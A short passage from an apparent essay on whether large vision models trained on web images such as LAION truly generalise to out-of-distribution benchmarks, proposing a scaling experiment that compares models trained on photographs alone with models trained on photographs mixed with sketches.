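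The case for generalisation is stronger on photographs. LAION contains few pictures that are unusually similar to those in ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, and deleting them made almost no difference. Larger models also did better on LAION-C's distortions, which they had probably never trained on, but patch size and fine-tuning complicate the LAION-C comparison. The web also surely contains many pictures of cluttered rooms and oddly angled objects that don't closely match any test picture.

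A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on photographs only, train the same sizes on an equally large mixture of photographs and renditions such as sketches, and compare the two scaling exponents on renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues varied the amount of data but used a single model size, ViT-B/32. If larger models trained only on photographs were barely better at classifying sketches than smaller ones, the gains from model size on ImageNet-Sketch would come from learning more about sketches in the training data. If the two exponents were similar, larger models would be generalising better to a style they hadn't trained on.
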